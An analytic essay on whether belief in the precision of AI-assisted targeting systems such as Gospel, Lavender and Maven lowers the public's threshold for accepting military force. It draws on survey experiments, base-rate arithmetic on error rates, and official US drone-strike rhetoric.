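# How belief in the precision of AI-assisted targeting affects public consent to military force

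## What precision, consent and threshold mean

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to help armed forces decide whom or what to attack. The software sorts through satellite images, intercepted calls and other intelligence, and suggests people, vehicles or buildings as targets. If a person accepts or rejects each suggestion, the software is an AI decision-support system. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The best-known decision-support systems are Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes reports that such systems had a central role in US and Israeli operations against Iran.

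Governments describe AI-assisted strikes as precise. Critics answer that a public that expects strikes to hit only the right people will agree to strikes it would otherwise have refused. The question is whether believing that AI makes strikes accurate makes a democracy more willing to strike. This is mostly a question about beliefs, which can affect consent even if they are false.

### What makes a strike precise

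On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and did so because the school was the building on the target list. US military intelligence still had it down as part of the naval base next door, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, although a fence had divided the two since 2016 at the latest. Weapon accuracy is how close a munition lands to the point at which its crew aimed it, and by that measure nothing went wrong. Target identification is the judgment that the person or building at that point is a lawful military target, and that judgment was wrong. (Accounts differ on AI's part in the error. The sources behind Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Bloomberg later reported, in an investigation summarised by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School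 That Killed 123 Children*, that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes.)

Engineers measure weapon accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aimpoint inside which half the munitions land. *Precision attack and international humanitarian law* (Schmitt, 2005) gives a CEP of about 20 feet, from as far as 15 miles away, for the Joint Direct Attack Munition, an ordinary bomb with a satellite-guided tail kit. If the misses follow a bell curve in every direction, the share landing beyond a distance $r$ is $2^{-(r/\text{CEP})^2}$, so about one bomb in sixteen misses by more than 40 feet. CEP also doesn't measure how far the explosion reaches. According to RTÉ's *Why the term 'precise' masks the real damage weapons cause*, the US Air Force Weapons School counts a weapon as precise if its CEP is within three metres, but a Hellfire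 missile, the one US drones most often carry, kills people 15 to 20 metres from where it lands.

None of these figures shows whether the aimpoint was the right one. For that reason Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, treats accuracy as only one part of precision, which also includes finding the target, identifying it and checking the result. He cites two attacks on a Red Cross warehouse in Afghanistan, where the bombs landed very accurately on a building that coalition forces had misidentified. Other writers reverse the terms. In The Strategy Bridge's *Targeting Clausewitzian Judgments*, precision means hitting what one aimed at and accuracy means having aimed at the right thing. An official who calls a strike precise may mean that the weapon hit its aimpoint or that the target was the right one, and listeners may well assume both.

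Perceived precision is how accurately people believe a strike will hit the right target and spare others, regardless of the actual record. It combines a judgment about whether the weapon will land where it is aimed with one about whether the target was correctly identified. Television viewers who watch a missile steer along a city street see evidence only of the weapon's accuracy, but many will probably also assume the attacker knew who was inside the building. Claims about AI encourage that assumption more than claims about guided bombs do, because commanders use the software to identify targets.

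### Three forms of consent

Democratic consent is public acceptance of military force. People can give or withhold it in opinion polls, at elections, and through their representatives' votes, and the results may differ.

Approval in a poll requires no sacrifice from the respondent and binds nobody. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) compiles 13 US polls on drone strikes from February 2012 to May 2013, in which support ranged from 53 to 83 per cent. In those years the United States was striking targets in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, in conflicts to which it was not a declared party. Political scientists call public approval of this kind a "permissive consensus" when it leaves leaders free to act. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) applies the phrase to military AI and adds that campaigners can also mobilise public opinion to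 restrict the technology's use.

Voters can punish or reward leaders for a war at elections, but they do so afterwards and weigh the war against prices, schools and everything else. To judge the war, they also need to know what happened before they vote. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relays an October 2026 Bloomberg report that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had told staff to withhold the Minab findings until after the November midterm elections at the earliest.

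Authorisation by a legislature is the most formal kind of consent. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, though presidents have often used force without a declaration. Legislators who never vote on a war can still question it. In July 2026, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release findings from a probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Nearly all the experimental evidence on precision concerns the first form of consent, approval by survey respondents, and may not apply to the other two.

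### What it means to lower the threshold

The threshold for force is how strong the case must be before a public or a government accepts a strike. It falls when people accept force in cases where they would previously have refused it. This differs from preferring one weapon to another after the decision to strike has been made. Suppose a researcher tells respondents that the government will attack a militant camp, and asks whether it should send a drone or a piloted aircraft. Even if 80 per cent pick the drone, the researcher does not know whether its availability made anyone more willing to accept the attack.

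Walsh and Schulzke start from the idea that people weigh the benefits of force against its costs. A crude version is that a person supports a strike when

$$pB > M + H$$

where $p$ is the chance that the strike succeeds, $B$ is the benefit if it does, $M$ is the expected loss of one's own soldiers and $H$ is the expected harm to civilians. Someone who comes to believe that strikes are precise will raise their estimate of $p$ and lower their estimate of $H$. A smaller $B$ is then enough, which is to say that the threshold has dropped.

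The formula also shows why results about drones only partly apply to AI. A drone keeps its pilot out of danger, which lowers $M$, and it may also be more precise. Software that picks targets for a piloted jet leaves $M$ roughly unchanged. Results about drones are therefore weak evidence about AI targeting if drones raise support mainly because no pilot can die, but much better evidence if they raise it because people expect fewer civilian deaths.

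Polls rarely separate concern for pilots from concern for the people on the ground. In June 2014, when Americans were debating whether to attack the Islamic State, CBS and the *New York Times* found that 56 per cent favoured drone strikes and 43 per cent favoured strikes by manned aircraft. At least one American in eight therefore favoured drone strikes but not manned ones. For those people the weapon probably decided whether force was acceptable, but the percentages don't show which concern they had in mind.

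### The causal chain

The critics' argument has seven links: system, claim, belief, support, decision, harm and correction. A military adopts a system that suggests targets. Officials claim that the resulting strikes are precise. On 2 March 2026, for example, Hegseth spoke of "the most lethal and precise air power campaign in history" (quoted in The Intercept, 2026), though the phrase covers the whole air campaign, so listeners would have to connect it to AI themselves. People believe the claim and support strikes they would otherwise have opposed. Leaders who know they have that support decide to strike more often. Some of the strikes kill civilians. Investigators and journalists then find out what happened, and the public either corrects its belief or does not.

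The argument depends on every step leading to the decision, and any of them can fail. People may discount what officials tell them, or believe it and still oppose the war, and leaders may ignore polls. Belief in precision could also lower the government's threshold without changing public opinion, since Walsh and Schulzke allow that political leaders may themselves come to see drones as effective, low-cost weapons.

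More precise strikes do not necessarily mean fewer deaths overall, either. If better targeting halves the civilians killed per strike but the government launches three times as many strikes, the total rises by half. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can also do damage without introducing an error, because it can quickly turn faulty intelligence into many strikes while leaving people fewer chances to check it.

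Correction is the slowest step. More than 120 days after the Minab strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the US government had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

### Two rival predictions

Scholars disagree about what a belief in precision does to support, and both predictions are plausible.

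One argument is that precision makes people permissive. Walsh and Schulzke describe critics' fear that Americans who would find the massive bombing of a city unconscionable might accept a series of precise attacks on it, assuming that hardly any civilians would suffer. A related argument concerns soldiers. Peter Singer, the writer on military robotics rather than the philosopher, warned in a passage quoted by Walsh that unmanned weapons let politicians avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter". This is the moral hazard argument, that people take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. It works through $M$, so it could be right about drones even if it has little to do with precision.

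The other prediction is that precision makes people less forgiving. Walsh (2013), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, argued that people adjust their expectations to the weapon, and so tolerate civilian deaths less when it is precise. Someone who expected ten deaths may take five as good news, while someone who expected none will see five as a failure or a crime. Schmitt had noticed the same thing among observers of war. He thought that armed forces, by advertising how discriminating they were, had helped create a presumption that any civilian death was the result of carelessness.

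One prediction mostly concerns what people accept before a strike and the other how they react after it, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The same person could approve a strike because it sounded precise and turn against it after seeing the bodies. Which effect is stronger would then depend a good deal on whether and how soon the public learns of the deaths. A government that promises precision and then withholds or disputes the casualty figures might gain the extra support and avoid much of the anger.

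People can also approve of strikes and worry about them at the same time. OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians* cites a 2015 Pew Research Center finding that 58 per cent of Americans approved of drone strikes against extremists, while 80 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that the strikes endangered innocent civilians. At least 38 per cent must have held both views, so many people backed the strikes without being sure that they were precise.

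### How a survey experiment shows cause

A poll can find that people who believe AI is accurate also tend to support a strike. This pattern has at least three possible explanations. The belief may lead people to support the strike, people who already want the strike may persuade themselves to trust the tools, or something else, such as a general approval of military force, may produce both.

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents who thought AI beneficial were more supportive of military AI, as one would expect, but so were respondents who thought it risky. They suggest that some people who see AI as dangerous may conclude that their own side should have it. That may be right, but a survey of existing opinions cannot establish whether it is.

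In a survey experiment, the researcher changes one thing and randomly selects who sees the change. Walsh and Schulzke wrote three mock news stories about a planned US attack, identical except that the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Each respondent read one randomly assigned story and then said whether they supported the attack. Random assignment spread people with different party loyalties, views on war and levels of trust about evenly across the stories. If support differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the difference in the stories caused it.

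Suppose 500 people read that a strike's targeting software is highly accurate, and another 500 read the same story without that sentence. If support is 55 per cent in the first group and 48 per cent in the second, the estimated effect of the sentence is the difference, 7 percentage points. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the sentence probably raised support, but the size of the rise is very uncertain. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once, such as the weapon, the chance of success and the likely civilian deaths, so that researchers can compare how much each one affects support.

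Random assignment ensures that the story respondents read caused the difference in their answers, but not that the intended detail in the story did. In real wars leaders choose a weapon to suit the conflict, so a respondent who reads "drone" may also guess that the fight is small, distant, or against terrorists. Information equivalence is the requirement that a changed detail should not prompt such guesses. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) argues that earlier studies may have overstated how much drones raise support because they did not allow for this problem. Researchers can address it by stating the other facts of the conflict in every version, and by varying the stated risk of error directly instead of leaving respondents to infer it from the weapon. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*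 describes a study that took the direct approach in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, giving respondents different information about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

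## What AI targeting systems do and what their accuracy figures measure

A survey researcher can tell respondents that a strike has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, but such a figure is rarely available for real strikes. A strike comes late in a long process in which mistakes can enter at any stage, and an accuracy figure for the software usually covers only one of those stages.

### From raw data to damage assessment

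A force collects data, detects something in it, identifies what or whom it has found, selects a target, approves an attack, strikes, and assesses the damage. Much the same sequence appears in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, and in Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which walks through an invented attack using real types of software, though the two divide the process slightly differently.

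AI targeting systems sort more data than people could read, including phone calls and phone locations, satellite and drone images, social media posts and old intelligence files. They use machine-learning software, which finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The results can be no more accurate than the data. Six Israeli officers told the *New York Times* that databases of suspected militants in Gaza sometimes held outdated entries (Kingsley, 2024, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*). Human Rights Watch (2024) found that population figures in the source code of an Israeli military website matched a ten-year-old census. The Minab strike also began with an outdated entry, in that case for a building.

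Detection means marking an object, a change or a phrase that may matter. The Washington Post described an Israeli algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. The tools also raise false alarms. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and Israeli software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

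Identification links what was detected to a particular person or purpose. Kingsley reported that one common Israeli method was to compare a phone's location with its owner's home address. If they roughly matched, the software flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to check whether the speaker was the right man. The method's weak point is the link between phone and owner, because people in a war zone change numbers and lend or lose their phones.

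At the selection stage, the software typically supplies a probability, and people choose the cut-off above which someone or something counts as a target. A high cut-off misses more fighters, but setting it low could amount to an "effectively indiscriminate campaign against a population", according to RUSI's commentary.

Before approving an attack, an officer weighs the target's military value against the number of civilians who may die, often with advice from a military lawyer. Software may also estimate that number. In Gaza, the Israeli military divided the territory into 620 sectors, compared phone activity in each with pre-war levels, and typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. A soldier told the Post about a program that showed a green light if it estimated a building's occupancy at 25 per cent or less. Such estimates do not account for children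 without phones, flat batteries, or families who crowd together for shelter. Officers may also trust the software more than they should, a tendency called automation bias. In Israel, they could not always tell when they were relying on it, because reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm.

A target may leave before the weapon arrives. In November 2023 the Israeli military launched a strike against a money changer linked to the militant group Islamic Jihad, seven hours after its last check on him. He was somewhere else, and the strike killed two women.

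In the last stage, analysts work out what the strike did. Software can help them sift the evidence, and they can feed the results back into the models as corrections. Without these corrections, a model keeps its original errors and may get worse. Eleven officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilian dead even when it reviewed its strikes, so it had almost no way of checking whether the phone-based estimates were accurate.

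### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical sites as targets. It uses intercepted communications, satellite images and social media data to produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other supposed military targets. An intelligence analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to a "target bank", a list of sites ready for attack. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said that analysts had been producing 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel generated 100 a day. In November 2023 the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

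Lavender identifies people as suspected militants. Human Rights Watch bases its account partly on a 2023 talk by the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence division, who described either Lavender or a closely related system. The method is positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the software files on people whom the military already regards as militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, including most civilians and some unidentified militants. The software finds features that the known militants share and scores the rest of the population by resemblance. A book by the unit's commander suggests features such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In wartime, many civilians also change phones and move house often.

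The best-known figures come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. About two weeks into the war, the army approved its wholesale use. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers' accounts are not fully consistent, since another said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which would put much of it before the approval.

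In its reply to the *Guardian*, which published the same allegations, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one, and called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database". In a longer statement (2024, last updated in October 2026), the IDF said that both tools only direct an analyst's attention and that neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target. It said the analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk, in which the speaker said of his tool, "We rank the results and determine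 the threshold".

Later reporting fully supports neither account. The Post found that vetting a suggestion from Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, the military required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender suggestion, and when the war began it cut that to one. Some soldiers skipped even that, and at certain times the only check was that the target was male. Kingsley found that practice varied by unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it.

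*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further and calls the claim that officers had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". It cites the Post's investigation, but that investigation seems to me to support a weaker conclusion, that very short checks happened but were not standard everywhere.

 The IDF mostly describes its written procedures and the officers describe what they did in a hurry, so both could be largely truthful.

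### The Maven Smart System

The US equivalent grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that deployed algorithms to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how it works. Contractors trained computer-vision algorithms on vast quantities of drone and satellite footage to mark people, vehicles and other objects in new images. The Maven Smart System, a display built by the software company Palantir, puts those detections on one screen with radar, text and other feeds. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the display had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

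OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) illustrates the human role with a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers agreed that it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven, twenty people could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff. US Central Command has since reportedly used Maven extensively against Iran.

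Maven's vision algorithms perform an easier task than Lavender, since soldiers can look at a picture and agree on whether it shows a tank. They are less useful when the object is an ordinary vehicle, because detecting it does not show who is inside. During the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

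Maven's published accuracy figures measure object recognition. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into its first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Lavender's 90 per cent figure measures a different task, so it does not show that Lavender is more accurate than Maven.

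### Why one accuracy figure says little

Even for a single task, "accuracy" can mean several things. Sensitivity is the share of fighters whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of non-fighters whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are fighters, and it matters most to anyone who has been flagged.

Take an invented territory with 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and software with 95 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity.

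| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 28,500 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Non-fighters | 19,400 | 950,600 | 970,000 |
| Total | 47,900 | 952,100 | 1,000,000 |

The software flags 47,900 people and is right about 28,500 of them, which is 59.5 per cent. Two flags in five are wrong. Yet it classifies 979,100 of the million people correctly, so an official could truthfully call it 97.9 per cent accurate. (Software that never flagged anybody would be 97 per cent accurate.)

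The false flags pile up because non-fighters outnumber fighters by more than thirty to one, and even 2 per cent of a very large group is a lot of people. In general, if $s$ is sensitivity, $c$ is specificity and $b$ is the share of fighters in the population,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{sb}{sb + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

If only 3,000 of the million adults were fighters, about one in eight of the same software's flags would be correct. If analysts used it only on a group in which half the people were fighters, about 98 per cent of its flags would be correct. A test result from one setting therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another.

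Moving the cut-off also changes the result. Suppose that a lower cut-off raises sensitivity to 99 per cent and reduces specificity to 95 per cent. The software now flags 1,200 more fighters, but it also flags 29,100 more people who are not fighters, and only 38 per cent of its flags are right. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described something close to this in Gaza. They said that they attacked at a lower cut-off on days when they ran short of targets, and that Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers when commanders defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

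Lavender's reported 90 per cent figure came from checking people it had flagged, so it resembles a positive predictive value. If that rate held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 of them had no tie to Hamas. Since Gaza has some 2.3 million residents, Lavender would also have left about 99.8 per cent of the territory's non-militants unflagged. Both percentages would accurately describe the same list, but they would leave very different impressions. The 90 per cent figure applies only to the cut-off in use when staff took the sample, and it does not measure how many militants Lavender missed.

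Human review can improve these odds if it adds new information. Suppose half of the 19,400 people wrongly flagged in the invented territory are women and all the fighters are men. Checking that each target is male would remove the 9,700 women from the list but leave the 9,700 wrongly flagged men, raising the share of correct flags from 59.5 to about 75 per cent.

### What the figures leave out

These calculations depend on an agreed definition of a fighter. The sample check on Lavender reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed its police. The law of war, as the IDF summarises it, permits attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people directly taking part in hostilities. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers told +972 Magazine that they used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training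 data. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification. Gospel has a similar problem with buildings. Human Rights Watch cites media reports that its target categories included "power targets", civilian structures that Israel attacked to put pressure on Hamas through the public.

A correct label can also go out of date. The Post's source said facial recognition seemed to accurately match people in Gaza to photographs of Hamas members, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether those people were still active.

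Positive predictive value measures whether the target was the right person. Its largest omission is harm to everyone else in the building, including the target's family. Kingsley reported that on 7 October 2023 Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers had often approved strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten. The IDF acknowledged that its rules had changed and maintains that it assesses each strike individually.

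The number of bystander deaths that commanders accept can easily affect the civilian death toll more than the accuracy of the software does, and no accuracy figure includes it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a force attacks 100 flagged people at home, that 90 of the flags are right, and that each strike kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 500 bystanders and ten wrongly identified targets, or 510 civilians in all. Perfect identification would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and reduce the total to 450. If the force instead kept the same software but refused any strike likely to kill more than one bystander, the total would be at most 110, as long as its estimates were right.

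### The case for the software

Defenders of these systems argue that people make mistakes too, and that software can prevent some of them. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the finding. One of +972 Magazine's own sources said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

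The IDF argues that analysts who can see all the relevant intelligence at once make fewer errors, and it told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage". Combining sources could reduce errors. Suppose a force in the invented territory attacks only people flagged by two separate sources, each with 95 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity. If the sources err independently, false flags fall from 19,400 to 388, and nearly 99 per cent of the remaining flags are right, although the force misses 2,925 fighters instead of 1,500. Because a second source can remove so many false flags, it matters a great deal that Israel relaxed its two-source rule. It matters just as much whether the sources are independent. If a militant gives his phone to his brother, the call records and the location data will both point to the brother, and combining them in software will make the result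 look more certain without making it more accurate.

Software could also help spare civilians. RUSI's commentary suggests that a planner could use it to compare how many civilians different weapons and locations would put at risk, faster than any person could, and then change the plan or call off the strike. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, claims more broadly that finding enemy capabilities faster shortens the war and so reduces casualties.

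All of this depends on whether a military uses the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. RUSI's commentary concludes that Israel used AI in Gaza to expand and speed up its targeting. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who thinks Western militaries must adopt such tools, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but not, in his view, its quality. Shabibi found no evidence that the US system Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. In its public account of Gospel and Lavender, the IDF asserts that they reduce errors but gives no error rate from before or after their introduction.

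## How claims of precision become public beliefs

Few voters will ever see an error rate for a targeting system, so most form their beliefs from how officials describe strikes. For the US drone campaigns, there is a record of when officials gave such descriptions, because the Obama administration said little about the strikes at first and then defended them at length between 2011 and 2013.

### From accurate weapons to safe strikes

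On 30 April 2012 Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, gave a speech that Mother Jones' *What Obama’s Counterterrorism Chief Won’t Say About Drone Strikes* (2012) describes as the first official acknowledgement that the administration was killing Al Qaeda members abroad. In the speech, *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy*, Brennan (2012) started from a fair technical point, that a drone can watch a place for a long time and then hit a small target with a small warhead. But in a single sentence he moved from weapon accuracy, the aircraft's ability "to precisely target a military objective", to target identification, suggesting that no earlier weapon had let the United States "distinguish more effectively between an al-Qa'ida terrorist and innocent civilians". A missile's guidance system does not help identify the people it is aimed at.

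The drone's camera may help. Brennan said that a remote pilot might have a clearer picture of the target and of any civilians nearby. But a clear picture of a man doesn't show what he has done. The government relied on intelligence for that, which Brennan declined to discuss beyond saying that officials needed a "high degree of confidence" in the person's identity.

That standard did not cover every strike, either. The CIA also had authority in Pakistan and Yemen to carry out "signature strikes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brennan defends U.S. drone attacks despite risks to civilians* (2012). In these, it targeted fighters by their pattern of behaviour, without knowing their names. In his speech, Brennan defended only strikes on specific suspects. He also compared a terrorist to a tumour that drones could remove with "surgical precision". A surgeon normally has a biopsy result before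 cutting, so listeners may assume from the phrase that the CIA had equivalent evidence. Zenko (2012), in *Targeted Killings and Unanswered Questions*, set the phrase beside General Colin Powell's remark, "As soon as they tell me 'surgical,' I head for the bunker", which Powell made in 1992, when he was America's most senior officer.

The year before that speech, Brennan moved from describing a policy to claiming a result. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US claims of no civilian deaths are untrue* (2011) quotes his answer to a question on 29 June 2011. He said that the United States did not take action that might endanger innocent people near a terrorist, a policy he was in a position to know. He then said that for nearly a year "there hasn't been a single collateral death", and credited the precision of American capabilities. Even a sincere policy can't establish that no civilians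 died in more than 100 CIA strikes, the number given in the ACLU's *Civilian Deaths from CIA Drone Strikes*. By April 2012 he was calling civilian deaths "exceedingly rare" and conceding that no weapon was perfect.

President Obama (2013) was more candid in a speech on 23 May, *President Obama Speaks on the U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy*. He called it "a hard fact" that US strikes had killed civilians. He also announced that the government would strike outside Afghanistan only with "near-certainty that no civilians will be killed or injured". This rule was demanding, but it depended on correct identification. Analysts who have mistaken a farmer for a militant can be nearly certain that a strike will kill no civilians, even though it will kill the farmer.

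Obama defended drone strikes mostly by comparing them with the alternatives. He said that conventional airpower was "far less precise than drones", that ground troops would bring more deaths on all sides, and that targeted strikes were therefore the option "least likely to result in the loss of innocent life". The strength of this argument depends on what the government would otherwise have done. Suppose a bombing raid would kill ten civilians and a drone strike would kill two. If the government would otherwise have bombed, the drone strike spares eight people. If it would otherwise have left the target alone, the strike adds two deaths, minus however many people the target would have gone on to kill. Obama argued that inaction would lead to far more civilian deaths, in American cities and in places like Sana'a and Mogadishu. He may have been right about some targets, but voters couldn't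 check the forecast for any of them. Many listeners probably also remember "more precise than bombing" simply as "precise", and take that to mean safe.

### Suchman and Zehfuss

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Lucy Suchman, a technology scholar at Lancaster University, uses Brennan's sentence as an example of a general mistake. She argues that official claims systematically confuse hitting a target accurately with identifying it correctly. Her title draws on *Inventing Accuracy*, Donald MacKenzie's 1990 book on nuclear missiles. Those missiles were aimed at known installations, so accuracy could reasonably mean landing on them. In counterterrorism the enemy wears no uniform, and most of the difficulty is in deciding who the enemy is.

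She compares Brennan's claim with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's data on strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 recorded deaths, 52 were of high-profile targets, and about three-quarters were categorized as "other". This suggests that outsiders could not tell who most of the dead were, which left the public with little basis for judging how well drones distinguished between people. The data don't show that most of the dead were the wrong people, because many of those listed as "other" may have been ordinary fighters.

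Suchman thinks that AI makes the confusion worse. She quotes a slide on which a defence contractor claimed that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Software is good at detecting movement in video, so unusual movement becomes a proxy for hostile intent. Eric Schmidt, a promoter of the technology and former chairman of Google's parent company, said in 2017 that AI was much harder to apply to terrorism than to traffic, because terrorism is rare and provides few examples to learn from. But Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, predicted that soldiers would have "perfect omniscience" over their area of operations. Suchman (2023), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, finds a similar ambition in a series of Pentagon programmes that sought complete, real-time awareness of every theatre of operations.

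She concludes that misidentification has no technological solution, which seems too strong. An independent second source of intelligence can rule out most false identifications, and software could help supply one. Her argument is much harder to answer when the dispute is about definitions, because better data will not settle whether a police officer who works for Hamas counts as a fighter.

In *War and the Politics of Ethics*, Maja Zehfuss argues that Western governments present their wars as protecting other people, which makes war seem permissible and sometimes required. But these wars also risk killing the people they are meant to protect, a problem that would remain even if every official claim were true. Precision bombing is one of the practices that make this paradox easier to accept. In her account, the commitment to ethics not only restrains war but also shapes how armed forces fight,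 which in turn shapes what people regard as ethical.

Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, cites Zehfuss for the point that once armed forces can avoid civilian deaths, they come under pressure to do so. It also notes that some officers in coalition operations can veto a strike if the risk to civilians is too high. But these constraints may apply more to procedure than to results. *Most humane of all weapons*, a history of precision doctrine, argues that the doctrine's advocates adopted the language of sparing civilians and redefined the norm around the targeting process rather than the resulting harm.

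Brennan's 2012 speech fits that description well. He quoted the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who had advised the government that the more it disclosed about "the robustness of the process", the more credible its claims of accuracy would be. Brennan then described legal reviews, debates between departments and repeated checks of the intelligence, but gave no count of strikes or of civilian deaths. A careful process is some evidence of a good result, but it is much easier for a government to describe than the result itself.

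Suchman and Zehfuss both study official texts and military practice, and neither measures what the public believes. If Suchman is right, better information about how targets are identified could correct the public's mistake. Zehfuss worries that a public with accurate information might accept more wars because the strikes really were precise.

### Why voters rely on cues

People who can't examine the evidence themselves rely on cues, such as a party leader's word or an institution's reputation. Secrecy left Americans with little else to judge by. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, had spent more than a year pressing for casualty figures, and the government would not confirm or deny that it had records of civilian deaths in CIA strikes. When Brennan then announced that there had been no civilian deaths, voters could not check his claim against the records.

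Congress was a weaker check than it appeared. In February 2013 Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that civilian casualties had "typically been in the single digits". The Council on Foreign Relations' *You Might Have Missed* reproduces her statement, which said that the figures came from the executive branch and that the committee had done its utmost to verify them. It adds that she later told journalists she did not know of reports that officials sometimes assumed any man of fighting age killed in a strike was a combatant. A voter who heard the same reassurance from the White House and a Senate committee might reasonably have thought they were independent sources, although both relied on the executive's figures.

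Distance has a similar effect. Drone crews may be thousands of miles from the people they attack, and they don't come home with stories of walking through the village afterwards. Obama, who was approving drone strikes, made an argument close to the critics' in his 2013 speech. He said the precision of the strikes and the secrecy around them could end up "shielding our government from the public scrutiny" that sending troops invites, and could lead a president to see drones as a cure-all.

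Party loyalty and trust in the military probably matter too. The political scientist John Zaller argued that people mostly accept the messages from politicians and the media that fit what they already value. Drone strikes increased under George W. Bush, a Republican, and peaked under Obama, a Democrat, so supporters of both parties had a president from their own party to reassure them. That reassurance and Americans' general support for their armed forces might help explain why majorities approved of the strikes in polls, but the polls don't separate these explanations.

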